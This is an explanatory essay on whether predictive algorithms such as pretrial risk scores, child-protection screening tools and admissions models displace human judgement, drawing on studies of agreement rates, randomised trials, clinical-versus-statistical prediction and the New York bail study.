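# Whether predictive algorithms displace human judgement in institutional decisions

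## How forecasts enter institutional decisions

Predictive algorithms are programs or written scoring rules that estimate how likely an outcome is for a particular person or case. Courts use them to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing, and hospitals use them to identify patients who are likely to become seriously ill. Lenders, employers and universities use them to sort applicants. In most of these settings a judge, doctor or manager still makes the final decision, considering the forecast along with other information. How much of the decision remains theirs is disputed.

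The dispute depends on a distinction between prediction and judgement. A prediction estimates how likely an outcome is in a given case. Judgement is everything else a decision needs: choosing the goal, weighing the possible errors, and considering what the data leave out. A judge who learns that a defendant has a 35% chance of missing court must still decide whether that risk is too high for release, given the harm that weeks in jail would do to someone who would have turned up.

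### Bail and four other decisions

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the defendant before trial on a promise to return, require cash bail, or order detention. These decisions are quick. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes Kentucky judges who heard about each case by telephone within 24 hours of booking and decided in a few minutes. In four Utah counties, judges made the first decision from a file alone, with no hearing (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026, *Triage Score*). The file held the charges, a sworn paragraph or two from the arresting officer and the results of any criminal-history search the judge chose to run. In a randomly selected group of cases, it also held a printout from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the most widely used pretrial risk tool in the country. Hundreds of localities in at least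 26 states have adopted the PSA (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025, *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota*).

Child-protection screening has a similar structure. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take reports of suspected abuse or neglect decide which ones to investigate. Since August 2016, they have had a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them, according to the county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. In diagnosis, a doctor may consult a model's estimate of the chance of disease before ordering a test or treatment. In hiring, a firm may rank applicants by a forecast of their job performance. University admission is one of the older examples. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a program that a British medical school developed in the 1980s to help sort its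 applicants, who far outnumbered its places.

### The parts of a decision

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, separates the information behind a decision into three kinds. The first, X, is recorded facts, such as the defendant's age, charges and criminal history. The second, U, is informative facts missing from the tool's data, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo. The third, ε, is noise, meaning cues that draw attention but carry little or no information about the outcome, such as the defendant's demeanour or the judge's fatigue.

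The tool's prediction is then a function of the recorded facts alone, f(X), while the judge's is a different function that also includes U and noise, g(X, U, ε). A judge may predict better than the tool because she has U, or worse because noise also affects her prediction or because she combines the recorded facts less consistently. In a courtroom, U and noise are hard to tell apart. The judge observes remorse and demeanour in the same face in the same few minutes, and only data on what defendants went on to do can show whether either one improves her prediction.

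To turn a prediction into a decision, people have to set a cut-off, the level of risk at which a case counts as high, and choose an action for each side of it. When a system applies such a rule and proposes the action, its output is a recommendation. A judge's final decision may also serve aims that no forecast measures. Judges consider retribution and deterrence in sentencing, for instance, whereas bail law limits them mainly to court appearance and public safety.

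### From parole tables to machine learning

Forecasts of this kind are about a century old. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 people paroled from Illinois prisons. He took 21 facts about each person, including the nature of the crime, age and number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. A table then gave the rate of success on parole for each range of counts. An editorial of the time, *Underpinning Parole in Illinois*, compared these "expectancy" tables to those used by life insurers. Critics objected almost at once that Burgess gave every fact the same weight, as Schuessler notes in a later history of parole prediction. Illinois still used the tool for decades. Stevenson and Cox (2026), in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, trace its language and purpose to the belief that a class of people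 born inferior was responsible for most crime, and that parole boards therefore had to sort "normals" from people beyond reform. They find the same basic framework in present tools, but do not think this history alone condemns them.

Most parole boards did not accept such tables until the 1970s. By then lenders were also scoring applicants for credit. Harcourt (2003), in *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category*, found that designers of prediction tools in criminal law gradually dropped family, social and neighbourhood background and kept the offence and the prior record. Machine learning, in which a program searches data for predictive patterns instead of following an expert's form, has spread widely in other fields. In crime risk assessment, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one deployed example, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Language models, which write summaries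 and drafts, are the latest addition.

### How a score is made

Developers first choose an outcome to predict, and the right choice is often not obvious. In Zuiderveen Borgesius's example, a firm that wants to predict who will be a good employee must decide whether that means selling the most or never being late. If poorer employees live further from work, a model that predicts punctuality will score them lower even when they are better at the job. Allegheny County now describes its score as an estimate of the likelihood of harm to a child within two years. In *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), the county described the predicted outcome as later placement in foster care. Placement is easier to find in the records than harm, but it also depends on decisions by officials and courts, so a model that predicts placement is partly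 predicting those decisions.

The British medical school's computer program learned from the files of earlier admissions rounds, so it predicted whether past selectors would have admitted an applicant. Those selectors had been biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program reproduced the bias.

Once they have chosen an outcome to predict, developers collect past cases whose outcomes are known and fit a formula to them. The PSA's developers used about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions, then checked the result on another 500,000, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Research Summary* (2021). They appear to have estimated the weights by logistic regression, a standard method for measuring how much each fact raises or lowers the odds of an outcome, and then rounded them to whole numbers. A clerk can therefore calculate a defendant's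 score by hand. The table shows the scoring for an invented defendant: a 21-year-old arrested for a non-violent offence, with another charge pending, one earlier misdemeanour conviction and one missed hearing in the past two years. The points come from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020).

| Recorded fact | Points for failure to appear | Points for new arrest |
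|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | not used | 2 |
| Charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 |
| One missed hearing in past two years | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 7 |
| Score on the scale of 1 to 6 | 4 | 5 |

A 23-year-old with the same record would not get the two points for age and would score 4 for new arrest. A third calculation, for violent arrest, gives a yes or no instead of a number, and this defendant would not be flagged.

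Most risk tools now used in criminal justice are simple weighted sums like this one. The main possible exception is COMPAS, a commercial product with many more inputs. Albright classes it as black-box machine learning, while Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite attempts to reconstruct it that suggest a roughly linear formula. The vendor publishes little about how it works, so outsiders cannot tell which description is right.

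Every jurisdiction that uses the PSA applies the same scoring formula, but each writes its own table linking scores to release conditions, so the same scores can lead to different recommendations. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* calls this table a Release Conditions Matrix. The judge in Utah received the scores, the facts behind them and the recommendation on the same printout. None of these estimates the effect of bail. As Imai and colleagues note, a risk score forecasts what will happen if the court does not intervene. Two defendants can have the same high score even if cash bail would prevent one from committing a new offence and make no difference to the other.

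### Cut-offs and the two kinds of error

A tool that sorts people into high and low risk can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a person rated high-risk who would have attended court and not been arrested. A false negative is a person rated low-risk who goes on to miss court or be arrested. Moving the cut-off between the two groups reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

Records from Pennington County, South Dakota, show the size of this trade-off. Zottola and colleagues followed 4,570 cases in which judges had released the defendant without cash bail, and reported the percentage that ended in a new arrest at each PSA score. The next table scales their results to 1,000 cases, about 372 of which ended in a new arrest, and applies three possible cut-offs.

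| Scores treated as high risk | People flagged | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 only | 173 | 87 | 286 |
| 5 and 6 | 352 | 179 | 199 |
| 4 to 6 | 592 | 324 | 104 |

At each of these cut-offs, at least half of the people flagged had no recorded new arrest. Lowering the cut-off from 5 to 4 would flag another 95 people who were later arrested and another 145 who were not. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how bad each kind of error is, which the data do not measure.

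The counts are also uncertain. The county recorded only the first event, whether a missed hearing or an arrest, so some people counted as false positives may have been arrested later. The sample also leaves out defendants who were given cash bail or held in jail. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because they see outcomes for only some decisions and cannot observe what a detained person would have done if released.

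Kentucky's older checklist shows how much a cut-off can matter. Defendants scored between 0 and 24 points, with 0 to 5 classed as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. From June 2011, state law recommended release without money bail for everyone below 14, which covered 90% of cases. Judges had been granting such release in 32% of cases. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 would have matched their existing practice, and the legislature could have chosen it instead of 14 without changing any of the predictions.

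### Measuring how well a tool predicts

Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, is a poor measure of a tool's usefulness. If fewer than 5% of defendants reoffend, a tool that labels everyone safe is right more than 95% of the time, yet it identifies none of those who reoffend. Researchers therefore usually report the area under the curve, or AUC, which does not depend on a cut-off. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who failed to appear or was rearrested had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did neither, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

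*Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial instruments and reported AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73, calling the results mostly "good to excellent". In this field, "good" starts at 0.64 and "excellent" at 0.71. Given one defendant who fails on pretrial release and one who does not, a tool with an AUC of 0.71 still ranks the pair wrongly nearly three times in ten. The scores are informative, but far from enough to identify which individuals will fail.

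A tool's average accuracy can also hide poor performance in a particular place. In Pennington County, the PSA's new-arrest scores had fair predictive accuracy, with an AUC of about 0.63 calculated from the published percentages, but its failure-to-appear scores were poor overall. Among white defendants, 84% of those with the lowest score attended all their hearings, compared with 53% of those with the highest. Among Native American defendants, the share who attended all their hearings instead rose from 43% at the lowest score to 60% at the highest. A judge there who relied on the PSA's national record would have been misled about most of the people in the sample, 63% of whom were Native American.

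Another limit of the AUC is that it measures only ranking, so a tool can rank people well while overstating everyone's risk. Detecting this requires a calibration test, which checks whether about 10% of the people given a 10% risk actually fail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that very few validation studies report one.

### Four settings, from no algorithm to automatic rule

Institutions differ in how much they ask of a forecast. Albright arranges the possibilities on a spectrum with four settings:

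- **No algorithm.** The official decides from the file, as a Utah judge did when the printout was absent.
- **Prediction only.** The official receives a score or risk level with no proposed action. Kentucky judges worked this way before June 2011, when court officers could mention the risk level but did not have to.
- **Prediction with recommendation.** The system also proposes what to do. Kentucky moved here when its law attached a recommendation to low and moderate risk.
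- **Rule that decides.** The output determines the result and no person chooses. An email spam filter is an everyday example.

Researchers who show that an algorithm outperforms judges are usually comparing judges deciding alone with the algorithm deciding alone, but most courts give judges a prediction or a recommendation and leave the decision to them. Albright found that adding a recommendation changed bail decisions even where judges already had the risk levels.

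Real systems do not always fit a single setting. Allegheny County's tool gives only a score for most referrals, but investigation is the default for those with the highest risk. Staff may still override that default. The *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff followed the default for 61% of these referrals between December 2016 and November 2018. In Kentucky, a judge who disagreed with the recommendation had to give a reason, but a few words to the court officer by telephone, such as "flight risk", were enough.

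## What it means for an algorithm to displace judgement

An algorithm displaces judgement when it determines some or all of what the responsible person used to decide by judgement. A judge who signs an order matching an algorithm's recommendation may have decided the case herself or copied the recommendation, and the court record looks the same either way. Identifying displacement therefore requires comparing how a person decides with the tool to how she decided before, or would decide without it. Displacement is not necessarily bad, since a tool may take over part of a person's judgement and produce better decisions.

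### Four forms

Replacement means that no person decides the individual case. Some public agencies work this way. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) described large agencies transformed by information technology, where the officials who once used discretion with individual clients had in some fields "vanished".

In deference, a person decides but follows the tool. The tool may have changed her mind, or she may think that departing from it would have bad consequences for her. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models the second possibility mathematically. A decision-maker with private information about a case receives a recommendation and incurs a penalty for going against it, so she follows it more often than its information alone would justify. The paper's examples are a judge who is reluctant to overrule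 a recommendation to jail someone and a doctor who fears the consequences of not testing a high-risk patient, either of whom may still believe that the recommendation is wrong.

In reshaping, the person still decides, and may often depart from the tool's output, but the tool changes what she pays attention to. A child-protection worker who sees a high score might ask what has changed in the family since the last report. Reshaping is the hardest form to classify because any new information changes what people think about. It counts as displacement only to the extent that the tool determines which facts the person considers, when she used to choose them herself.

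In relocation, someone else makes the judgement, earlier or elsewhere. When Kentucky's legislature chose its cut-off, it decided how much risk was acceptable, before any judge saw a case. Bovens and Zouridis concluded that system analysts and software designers had become the key actors in the agencies they described. Brayne and Christin (2021), in *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, found that predictive tools in policing and criminal courts moved discretion to less visible parts of the organisation.

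The forms often occur together. Replacing a benefits clerk also relocates judgement, because someone has to write the rule that the program applies.

### Authority and agreement

The simplest test of displacement is who has the formal authority to make or change the decision. A statute or procedure manual usually specifies this, which is enough to identify most cases of replacement. The test misses deference, since a judge who copies every recommendation has the same legal power as one who ignores them all. It also misses relocation, because bail law names the judge and not the people who wrote the table of release conditions. Having the power to override a tool also doesn't ensure that people use it well. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites experiments in which people typically misjudged when to depart from algorithmic advice.

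Another test is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the final decision matches the tool's recommendation. Researchers can calculate it from ordinary case records, but people's decisions often match a tool's recommendations even when the tool has no influence on them. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites Dhami and Ayton's 2001 finding that simple decision trees using a few facts could accurately model bail decisions in the UK. A judge who relies mainly on the charge and the criminal record will often match a tool that uses the same facts, even if she never sees its output.

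Suppose two officials, A and B, each match a tool's recommendation in 740 of 1,000 cases. Without the tool, A would have matched it in 700 of those cases and B in 500.

| | Official A | Official B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches without the tool | 700 | 500 |
| Matches with the tool | 740 | 740 |
| Net shift towards the tool | 4 percentage points | 24 percentage points |
| Fewest decisions the tool can have changed | 40 | 240 |
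| Most decisions the tool can have changed | 560 | 760 |

A and B both agree with the tool in 74% of cases, but the tool raised B's agreement rate six times as much as A's. If every change was towards the tool, A gave way in 40 of the 300 cases where A would otherwise have disagreed with it (13%), and B in 240 of 500 (48%).

Even the net shift does not determine how many decisions changed. The tool could have led A to agree with it in all 300 cases where she would have disagreed, and to disagree in 260 cases where she would have agreed. She would still match it 740 times, but 560 of her decisions would be different.

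*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether a judge saw the recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when it was shown, but most of that agreement would have occurred without the tool, since the decision also matched in 69.9% of cases when it was not shown. The difference is 5.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7 to 9.5.

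How often people agree with an algorithm also depends on how common each answer is. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs, with help from an AI tool. The tool marked only 11% of the findings as present, so a radiologist who answered "absent" every time would have matched it on 89% of them. Radiologists who saw the tool's answers from the start matched it on 91%, and those who had to make a provisional diagnosis first matched it on 89%. The second group changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses after seeing the tool's answers.

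The two-point gap understates the tool's influence on the first group. When the tool marked a finding as present, 71% of that group's diagnoses agreed with it, compared with 65% in the group that diagnosed first, although chance could explain that difference (p = 0.07). The evidence was clearer at the 60% confidence cut-off, above which the tool displayed a red flag. Crossing the cut-off raised a radiologist's chance of reporting the finding by an estimated 24 percentage points in the group that saw the flags at once and 11 in the group that diagnosed first.

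### What would have happened without the tool

A more direct test is counterfactual dependence, meaning whether the decision would have been different without the tool. The idea comes from the philosophy of causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains David Lewis's view that one actual event causally depends on another if the first would not have occurred without the second. In a bail case, the question is whether the judge would still have ordered detention without the recommendation.

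Nobody can observe the same hearing both with and without the algorithm. A randomised trial can compare average decisions across many cases, but it cannot identify the defendants for whom the algorithm changed the decision.

Lewis also recognised that something can be a cause even when the outcome does not depend on it. In a standard example, two assassins aim at a dictator. One fires and kills him, and the other, seeing this, holds back. The first assassin caused the death, although the second would have killed the dictator anyway. A recommendation can pre-empt a judge's reasoning in the same way. Suppose a tired judge reads "detain" and signs without opening the file. Without the recommendation, she would have read the file and still ordered detention. The recommendation determined her decision, even though the outcome would have been the same without it. Lewis dealt with such examples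 by tracing the chain of events between cause and effect. For a court, this means collecting evidence about how judges reach decisions, such as whether they open the file.

The remaining test is whether the person could still decide competently without the tool. It can reveal deskilling, a gradual loss of ability that might not yet affect any decision. But someone can have the ability and not use it, like the tired judge. People can also fail the test without having lost a skill. A new doctor who has never interpreted scans unaided didn't have that skill to begin with, although her profession may be losing it.

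### Three hard cases

A judge might read every file, form a view, then look at the recommendation and find that she agrees with it every time. Her agreement rate would be 100%, the same as that of a judge who copies the recommendation. But if she reached her first views on her own, the tool would not have displaced her judgement. To check this, a researcher needs a record of those views. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore assume access to the person's own prediction from before she sees the advice.

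Even that record would not show how she would respond to conflicting advice, because her first decision matched the tool's recommendation in every case. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that researchers cannot infer reliance from such cases. Her response to a recommendation based on an obvious error in the file would be more informative. After ten years with the tool, she may also have learned to weigh cases as it does, which would explain the agreement. Her decisions from before the tool arrived would therefore be a better comparison.

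An official who overrides three recommendations in ten, chosen at random, exercises no judgement about the cases, although he looks more independent because his agreement rate is 70%, almost the same as the Dane County judge's without the tool. He releases 70% of the people the tool would release and 30% of those it would detain, so changing the recommendation for a given defendant changes the chance of release by 40 percentage points. His overrides also make him less accurate. If the tool is right in 80% of cases, he is right in only 62%: 56% in which he follows a correct recommendation and 6% in which he reverses a wrong one. A high override rate is evidence of judgement only if the overrides are related to the facts of the cases, such as information missing from the tool's data.

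The third case is a doctor who follows a tool because she knows it predicts better than she does. Suppose it estimates that her patient has a 12% chance of cancer, and she decides this is high enough to justify a biopsy. She has accepted its prediction but kept the judgement about what to do. If the tool instead recommends a biopsy and she follows it, she also accepts someone else's view of how bad a missed cancer is compared with an unnecessary procedure. Such deference may be sensible, but deciding to trust the tool was a judgement, and she has to keep making it because the tool may do worse with patients unlike those in its data.

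The tool can displace her judgement whether or not she is right to rely on it. Researchers who study "appropriate reliance" often compare a person's first answer, the advice and the final answer. They distinguish someone who drops a wrong answer for correct advice from someone who drops a correct answer for wrong advice, an error closely related to automation bias. In both cases, the tool's answer replaces the person's own. Some measures also count mistakes that the tool did not cause. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reports that the traditional approach classes a wrong final answer as over-reliance when the advice was wrong, even if the person had made the same mistake before seeing the advice.

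### The college admissions experiment

These measures need a correct answer to compare decisions with, and selective university admission does not have one. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, therefore measured algorithmic sensitivity, which is how much the decision on the same case changes when a more favourable score appears in place of a less favourable one. In symbols:

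AS = E[Y(high) − Y(low)]

Y is 1 if the university admits the applicant and 0 otherwise, and E is the average across applicants. If the university would admit 40% of a group when officers saw the higher scores and 30% when they saw the lower ones, algorithmic sensitivity would be 10 percentage points.

The experiment took place at a highly selective US university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. The university had made standardised tests optional during the pandemic, and applications had risen. It introduced scores from 1 to 10 to help officers decide which applications to read first and avoid overlooking strong candidates. The scores came from models trained to predict the university's past decisions.

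Because deliberately giving some applicants worse scores would have been unethical, Lee and colleagues used the fact that similarly accurate models can disagree about the same person. They trained one model on the previous year's applicants and another on the previous two years', using the same method and kinds of information. On applicants from 2020–21 who were not in the training data, the models' AUCs were 0.87 and 0.88. But the models gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants in the experiment. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score to show officers, who did not know which model it came from.

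The researchers could detect an effect only among the 14,305 applicants whose two scores differed. They compared admission rates separately for the applicants each model favoured, then averaged the results.

| Applicants | Number | Admission rate with higher score | Admission rate with lower score | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 gave the higher score | 7,166 | 4.5% | 4.2% | +0.3 (−0.7 to +1.2) |
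| Model 2 gave the higher score | 7,139 | 4.3% | 3.7% | +0.6 (−0.3 to +1.5) |
| All with different scores | 14,305 | 4.4% | 4.0% | +0.4 (−0.2 to +1.1) |

The overall estimate was 0.42 percentage points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.21). If officers had simply followed the scores, larger gaps between the two scores should have produced larger effects. But the higher score went with more admissions at some gaps and fewer at others.

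This is good evidence against a large absolute effect but weaker evidence against a large relative one, because so few applicants were admitted. At the top of the confidence interval, a higher score would raise the chance of admission by 1.1 percentage points on a base of 4.0%, an increase of about a quarter.

The researchers also looked at applicants who received a 9 or 10 from at least one model, about 9% of whom got in. They report an average effect of −0.5 percentage points for this group, but the admission rates they list give about +0.5, so the sign appears to be reversed. The corresponding interval runs from roughly −1.4 to +2.4 points, which again does not rule out an increase of about a quarter in their admission rate.

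### What the near-null result leaves open

Every applicant in the experiment had a score, so the experiment cannot show how having scores affected decisions. If officers read high-scoring applications first and gave them more attention, this would have affected both groups. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) makes the related theoretical point that people's response to a recommendation depends on the whole rule that produces it. For example, a recommendation to hire someone means little if the algorithm recommends everyone. Lee and colleagues changed which score an officer saw for each applicant but kept the scoring system as a whole much the same.

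The two scores were also fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.75, and 45% of the disagreements were by a single point. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if an applicant whom both models rated 9 had appeared with a score of 2.

It also cannot explain why officers responded so little. They may have largely ignored the scores, or relied on them while treating small differences as unimportant. Lee and colleagues argue that the scores mattered because applicants with higher displayed scores were much more likely to get in. But the models predicted the university's decisions, so that pattern would have appeared even if no officer had looked at a score.

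The university never automatically advanced or eliminated an applicant based on a score, and the scores came with no recommended decision. The result may not carry over to a court or agency where a score triggers a default decision.

Another field experiment shows how a tool can matter even when decisions do not track its scores. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied child-protection teams in a large Colorado county. The teams meet each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. In a trial covering 4,681 children, the researchers randomised whether a team could see each family's risk score, which was similar to the one used in Allegheny County. Workers could already look up nearly all the information behind the score.

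Without the tool, families with high scores were about as likely to be investigated as those with low scores. The tool barely changed this or the total number of investigations, so a test of algorithmic sensitivity would probably have found little. Yet hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% among children whose teams could see the score, and a combined measure of hospital visits linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Investigators also found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without the tool, which suggests that the teams had become better at choosing whom to investigate.

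Grimon and Mills looked for an explanation in the teams' discussion notes. When the score was available, notes were 4.3 percentage points more likely to contain words about timing and history, such as "new" or "prior" (p = 0.039), and 4.1 points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059). The researchers suggest that workers spent less effort piecing together a family's past and more on what the current report added to it. The evidence for this is modest, since a model that used the topics in the notes to predict whether a team had seen the score did only slightly better than chance (AUC of about 0.55). If the researchers are right, the score replaced some of the work of summarising a family's history, but workers still judged which families needed a visit.

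## The argument that forecasts should replace judgement

The child-protection teams in Colorado kept the final decision and used the score as one more piece of information. An argument that began in psychology in the 1950s goes further and would let the forecast decide. It has three premises:

1. A statistical forecast is at least as accurate as an expert's prediction.
2. The decision turns on that prediction, so once someone has set a cut-off, little else about the case matters.
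3. When experts depart from the forecast, they do more harm than good on average.

If all three premises are true, an institution will make better decisions by acting on the forecast without the expert. But one premise can be false while the others are true. A formula might predict missed hearings better than any judge even though bail ought to depend on more than missed hearings. And an expert who predicts worse than the formula overall might still improve decisions by overriding it in a few unusual cases.

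### Formulas against experts

The evidence on accuracy goes back to the first parole tables. When Burgess tested his count of favourable facts in Illinois, three prison psychiatrists also predicted how the parolees would do. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided, while the count gave a prediction for everyone.

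In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 such comparisons in his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He called a prediction clinical if a person weighed the facts informally, and statistical if a formula or table combined them. By Meehl's count, the statistical method did as well or better in all but one study, and it did so in that one too after later critics corrected a statistical error. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted first-year grades after reading a long file on each student and interviewing them. An equation with two inputs, an aptitude test score and high-school grades, was as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men.

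Another early study compared psychiatrists with a 30-item scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. When the published percentages are weighted by the number of patients, the scale was right for about 81% of the 343 patients and the psychiatrists for about 45%. Many of the scale's items were themselves clinical impressions. The scale replaced the way psychiatrists combined their observations, but someone still had to make those observations. A court could likewise ask a judge to record whether a defendant showed remorse and leave the weighing to a formula.

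In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues reviewed 136 studies comparing human judgement with mechanical prediction in medicine, mental health, education, criminal justice and other fields. They counted a study in favour of one method only if the gap in accuracy was fairly large, such as 60% of predictions correct against 50%.

| Result | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
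| Formula clearly more accurate | 64 | 47% |
| About equal | 64 | 47% |
| Expert clearly more accurate | 8 | 6% |

On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate than the experts. The experts had all the formula's information and more in most of the studies, and the formula never had more than the experts. The experts' training and experience made little difference to how they compared with the formulas. Grove and his colleagues had hoped to identify fields where experts do better, but the eight studies that favoured the experts had nothing obvious in common.

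These results support the premise as worded, since the formula was at least as accurate in 94% of the studies. They give less support to the stronger claim that formulas are usually more accurate, which was true in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the analysis. Grove and Meehl thought it fair to count ties for the formula because it generally costs less. But other considerations can favour human judgement when accuracy is equal. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* points out that people may prefer individual decisions by a human judge for moral reasons and see them as more legitimate.

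In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes explained why even crude formulas predict well. Experts are good at knowing which facts matter and in which direction. A formula that puts those facts on a common scale and adds them with equal weights often predicts nearly as well as one with carefully estimated weights. Facts that predict the same outcome tend to go together, so changing the weights has little effect on how cases rank. Experts lose accuracy when they combine the facts, because they weigh the same fact differently from one case to the next. Dawes also described models fitted to experts' own past judgements, which often predicted outcomes better than the experts did because they applied the experts' general policy consistently.

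### Noise

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein argue for formulas mainly on the grounds that human judgement is inconsistent. Sunstein defines noise as "unwanted variability in judgments". Dyevre and Shahvaroughi use the word for irrelevant cues, which are one cause of this variability. Kahneman and his co-authors asked underwriters at an insurance company to price the same cases. Executives expected two underwriters' prices to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%.

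The mathematics is simple. If several people estimate the same quantity, their average squared error is

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

where bias is how far their average estimate is from the truth and noise is the standard deviation of their estimates. Suppose a defendant's true risk of missing court is 30%. Judges' estimates average exactly 30% but have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, so their mean squared error is 0² + 20² = 400. A formula that always gives this defendant 40% has an error of 10² + 0² = 100. The formula is wrong every time and still does better. If it always gave 55%, its error would be 625 and the judges would do better.

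Replacing human judgement with a formula removes noise, but this improves accuracy only if the formula's bias is small enough. Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, add that inconsistency can limit the harm that bias does. An applicant whom one biased employer turns down may get a job from the next, but if every employer uses the same biased formula, they will all turn her down. Measuring only the size of errors misses this harm because it leaves out who suffers them.

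Formulas can also add variation of their own. In the college admissions experiment, two models with almost the same accuracy gave different scores to 73% of applicants. A university that uses one model gives identical applications the same score, but that score still depends on which years of data the university happened to use.

### The New York bail study

In most of the studies Grove and his colleagues reviewed, experts predicted an outcome. Judges setting bail record a decision, not a prediction, but Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) still tried to compare them with an algorithm in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. Their data covered arrests in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013, of which 758,027 led to a decision about pretrial release. They trained a machine-learning model on released defendants to predict who would fail to appear in court. The model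 was a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before.

The first obstacle was selective labels. The researchers couldn't assume that a jailed defendant would have behaved like a released one with the same record, because the judge may have jailed him for something she saw in the courtroom.

Kleinberg and his colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing lenient and strict judges. Cases in New York reach judges more or less at random, so both kinds see similar defendants. The researchers could take the people whom lenient judges had released, use the algorithm to pick out the riskiest, and ask what would have happened if a court had jailed them too. The next table shows the method with invented numbers.

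| For every 1,000 similar defendants | Released | Miss court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judges | 850 | 150 |
| Strict judges | 750 | 120 |
| Lenient judges' releases, minus the 100 whom the algorithm rates riskiest | 750 | 100 |

In this example, strict judges jail 100 more people than lenient ones and prevent 30 missed hearings, while the algorithm would prevent 50 by jailing the same number. The algorithm's figure requires no guesswork, because lenient judges released everyone it would jail and the court recorded whether those people attended their hearings.

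The method can't evaluate an algorithm that would release people whom even the most lenient judges jailed. The researchers had to assume how much riskier these people were than their records suggested, and they simulated the results under several assumptions.

The other obstacle was omitted payoffs, goals that a judge cares about but the comparison leaves out. A judge may release a risky defendant so that the defendant can keep his job. An algorithm that does better on missed hearings may therefore do worse on something the judge had good reason to value. Kleinberg and his colleagues chose bail partly because the law required these judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. They also checked whether judges' concern for defendants' jobs or marriages could explain the algorithm's gains, and the gains remained.

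According to simulations reported by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a city could use the algorithm's better ranking of defendants to reduce crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as before, or to jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means failure to appear in court. The algorithm could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities.

The study also found that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of risk, rather than only the next-riskiest. The judges seem to have given too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people facing minor charges and to treat low-risk people facing serious charges as dangerous. A model trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better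 at reducing crime than the judges did, the same pattern Dawes described.

This is strong evidence that New York's judges ranked defendants badly, but weaker evidence of how much would be gained by replacing them. The simulated rule would release some people whom every judge might have jailed, so researchers have to assume how those people would behave. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that when judges see facts that are missing from the data, researchers can generally calculate only a range of possible results for an algorithm. To get a single figure, they have to assume that among defendants with the same recorded facts, the judge's choice of whom to release is unrelated to risk. That amounts to assuming that judges learn nothing useful in court, which is part of what the comparison was supposed to test.

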